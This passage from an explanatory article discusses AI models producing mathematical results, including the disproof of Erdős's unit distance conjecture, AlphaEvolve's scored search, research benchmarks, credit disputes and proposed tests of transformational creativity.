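Readers need to understand a proof before they can judge its originality, and some of the manuscripts are hard to understand. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned the paper. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University was far more impressed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, he wrote that a human author would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics, for the manuscripts' result on the Riemann hypothesis.

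### What was new in the unit distance proof

Mathematicians have had more time to study an earlier result on a problem Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and his best arrangement was a square grid. In a large grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². One neighbour is one step right and eight up, for example, and another is seven left and four down. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all these distances into 1.

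Using 1,105 (65 × 17) instead doubles the neighbours to 32, but needs a much larger grid. In the best case the number of unit distances is about

$$n^{\,1 + c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $c$, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved him, by constructing point sets with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

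In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checked and simplified the argument. It starts by treating the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. There are many larger number systems, called number fields, and in suitable ones each number corresponds to a list of $f$ complex coordinates. Erdős's grid is the case $f = 1$.

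The model chose fields in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to any point moves every coordinate by one unit. Taking the points inside a large box and keeping a single coordinate of each then gives a set of points in the plane with many pairs one unit apart.

The crucial move is to let $f$ grow. Suppose the construction gives at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ pairs. With $n$ points, the number of pairs is then at least

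$$n^{\,\ln B / \ln A}$$

If $A$ were 100 and $B$ were 110, the exponent would be 1.02 for every $f$, so the gain would not shrink as $f$ grows. In Erdős's construction, $f$ stays at 1 and only the grid grows.

For $B$ to exceed $A$, there must be a great many numbers with absolute value 1. In the ordinary grid one can make them from primes that split in two. The prime 5 is $(2+i)(2-i)$, and

$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{3+4i}{5}$$

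has absolute value 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². In the larger fields, each suitable prime splits into $f$ such pairs, so $t$ primes allow $2^{tf}$ ways of picking one factor from every pair. These choices fall into classes, and comparing two choices from the same class yields a number with absolute value 1. The number of classes grows only like $C^f$ for some fixed $C$, so with enough primes some class must contain a huge number of choices.

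Nearly all the parts were known. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build infinite sequences of fields that stay under control in the required way, and later work had supplied versions with infinitely many splitting primes. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument for a different purpose. Others had used such sequences of fields to design codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions. The new steps were letting $f$ go to infinity for a question about points in the plane and connecting the known parts in the proof's two main lemmas. A published line of the model's reasoning includes the idea that enormous degree (a large $f$) may be a "source of possible counterexamples".

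The mathematicians rated this achievement differently. Noga Alon called it outstanding and described the use of number theory as elegant and clever. Bloom was impressed, but less so once he saw that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own. He thought a person would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, doubt Erdős, believe that number fields could help and know the right theory, and that few people would have met all four conditions. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, but he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because a proof of the conjecture would have seemed to need a major new idea. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt considered it the first autonomous AI result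 that was exciting in itself.

People also improved the proof. Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if one uses high powers of it, which made the original argument look needlessly complicated.

### Models paired with a checker

Some systems get new results by making many attempts and keeping the best. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs, an automatic scorer runs and scores them, and the model uses the highest-scoring ones to write the next round of programs.

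Suppose the task is to find four whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, with the largest number as small as possible. The obvious answer is 1, 2, 4 and 8. A program that outputs 3, 5, 6 and 7 scores better, because all 16 subset sums are still different and the largest number is 7 instead of 8. The scorer can confirm this with only a few additions, without an explanation of why it works.

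Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. The team learned to write better prompts as they went, and found that the system did better when they encouraged it.

One can credit the novelty in such a result to the model, the large number of attempts, or the people who chose the problem and wrote the scorer. Gowers said that before he saw the unit distance result, he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and eventually getting lucky.

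The Erdős benchmark partly tests whether luck explains such results. All five models had the same problems, tools, proof checker and nominal budget, and only Astra solved anything. If success came mostly from making many attempts and checking them, the other four should have had some success too. But the same $300 buys different amounts of work from different models, and two solutions are too few for a firm conclusion.

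The choice of question can also matter more than is apparent from the final result. OpenAI had used Astra to solve ten open problems in August, which cost roughly $2,000 in total according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an observer who says that two older models also proved one of the ten results once people had directed them to it. Knowing that a problem is solvable is itself a hint, so this doesn't show that the older models would have proved the result before Astra did.

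### Failed studies and disputed credit

AI systems have done less well in open-ended research, where nobody supplies a precise conjecture. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are very little evidence, and authors may judge work on their own topic harshly. Still, the outcome resembles that of the ideation studies, where the weaknesses appeared only after someone had carried out the ideas.

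Sometimes the dispute is about who had the idea. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because "helped" could mean anything from supplying the central insight to summarizing someone else's. Similarly, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for its Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI denies this.

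Outsiders can't settle such cases without a full record of what the model had read and what people told it. OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning for the 722 manuscripts. It did not release the prompts, according to Scientific American, as cited by International Business Times.

### Tests of transformational creativity

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can change the rules of a field. OMEGA calls some of its problems "transformative", but solving them requires a method the designers already know.

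The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a more demanding experiment, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the whole numbers $\tau(n)$ that appear when one multiplies out

$$q\,(1-q)^{24}(1-q^2)^{24}(1-q^3)^{24}\cdots = \tau(1)\,q + \tau(2)\,q^2 + \tau(3)\,q^3 + \cdots$$

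and states that $|\tau(p)| \le 2p^{11/2}$ for every prime $p$. For $p = 2$ this says that 24 is at most about 90.5. Anyone who can multiply can check small cases, but Pierre Deligne's proof of 1974 relied on a large body of geometry that others had spent decades building. A prover that started from the statement alone would probably have to invent something comparable. Sarnak named the proposal after AlphaZero, the program that learned chess from the rules without studying human games.

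The experiment would be hard to run on a chatbot because its training text is full of the theory that the test has to withhold. Developers would need to train a capable model on text that excludes both the theory and everything later authors wrote with it in mind.

Gowers proposes measuring the originality of a proof by how much help an expert would need to find it. If the shortest useful series of hints takes $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

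$$2^k + t$$

The formula includes $2^k$ because an expert without hints could try every possible series of hints of that length. "Look for a counterexample" takes a single bit, though Gowers would count it as more because almost nobody expected the conjecture to be false. He guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short series of hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related distance problem would need a longer one. Nobody has measured either length yet, and the results would depend on which experts take part.

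The First Proof project uses expert referees instead. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never published, and the referees judge the models' proofs for novelty and exposition as well as correctness. In the second round, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Referees can recognise an original argument, but the process needed 30 of them for 39 submissions and has to be repeated for every new system.

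Such tests are rare mainly because a benchmark needs a marking scheme in advance, while a transformation changes what counts as a good answer. Mathematicians may also take years to see whether a new concept is worth having. Solving set problems also doesn't involve choosing what to study. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Litt often finds it much harder to work out what the key intermediate results in his research should say than to prove them. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the questions in the October release, because they were so specific or contradicted expert opinion. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this.

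### Recombination or invention

One interpretation is that the models recombine existing ideas. They can draw on far more of the literature than any person can, and they can keep working on approaches that look unpromising. The unit distance proof fits this interpretation well because it applies a theorem from 1964 to a question from 1946. Research ideas generated by models also fit it, since they tend to connect existing topics.

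On the other reading, this is how invention normally works. Human mathematicians also build on known theorems, and in eighty years none of them had combined these. Breadth of knowledge explains the Erdős–Sós proof less well, because its outline needs only counting and induction, and any specialist since 1962 could have followed it. But mathematicians have had little time to study that proof, and it may turn out to resemble an older argument.

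The unit distance proof is clearly creative by Boden's definitions, because it combines known ideas and explores what existing number theory allows. It would have to do more to count as transformational. Guth and Katz's work brought tools into geometry that were later used to solve many other problems, whereas Bloom thinks the AI construction introduces no powerful new geometric tool, though it shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected.

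Two kinds of evidence could distinguish between the readings. First, a model trained only on mathematics from before a certain date could try problems whose later solutions needed new concepts, which would show whether it can solve them without being given those concepts. Second, if a model has invented a concept and not just a clever route to one answer, mathematicians should start using that concept in papers on problems the model never saw, though this evidence would take longer to appear.
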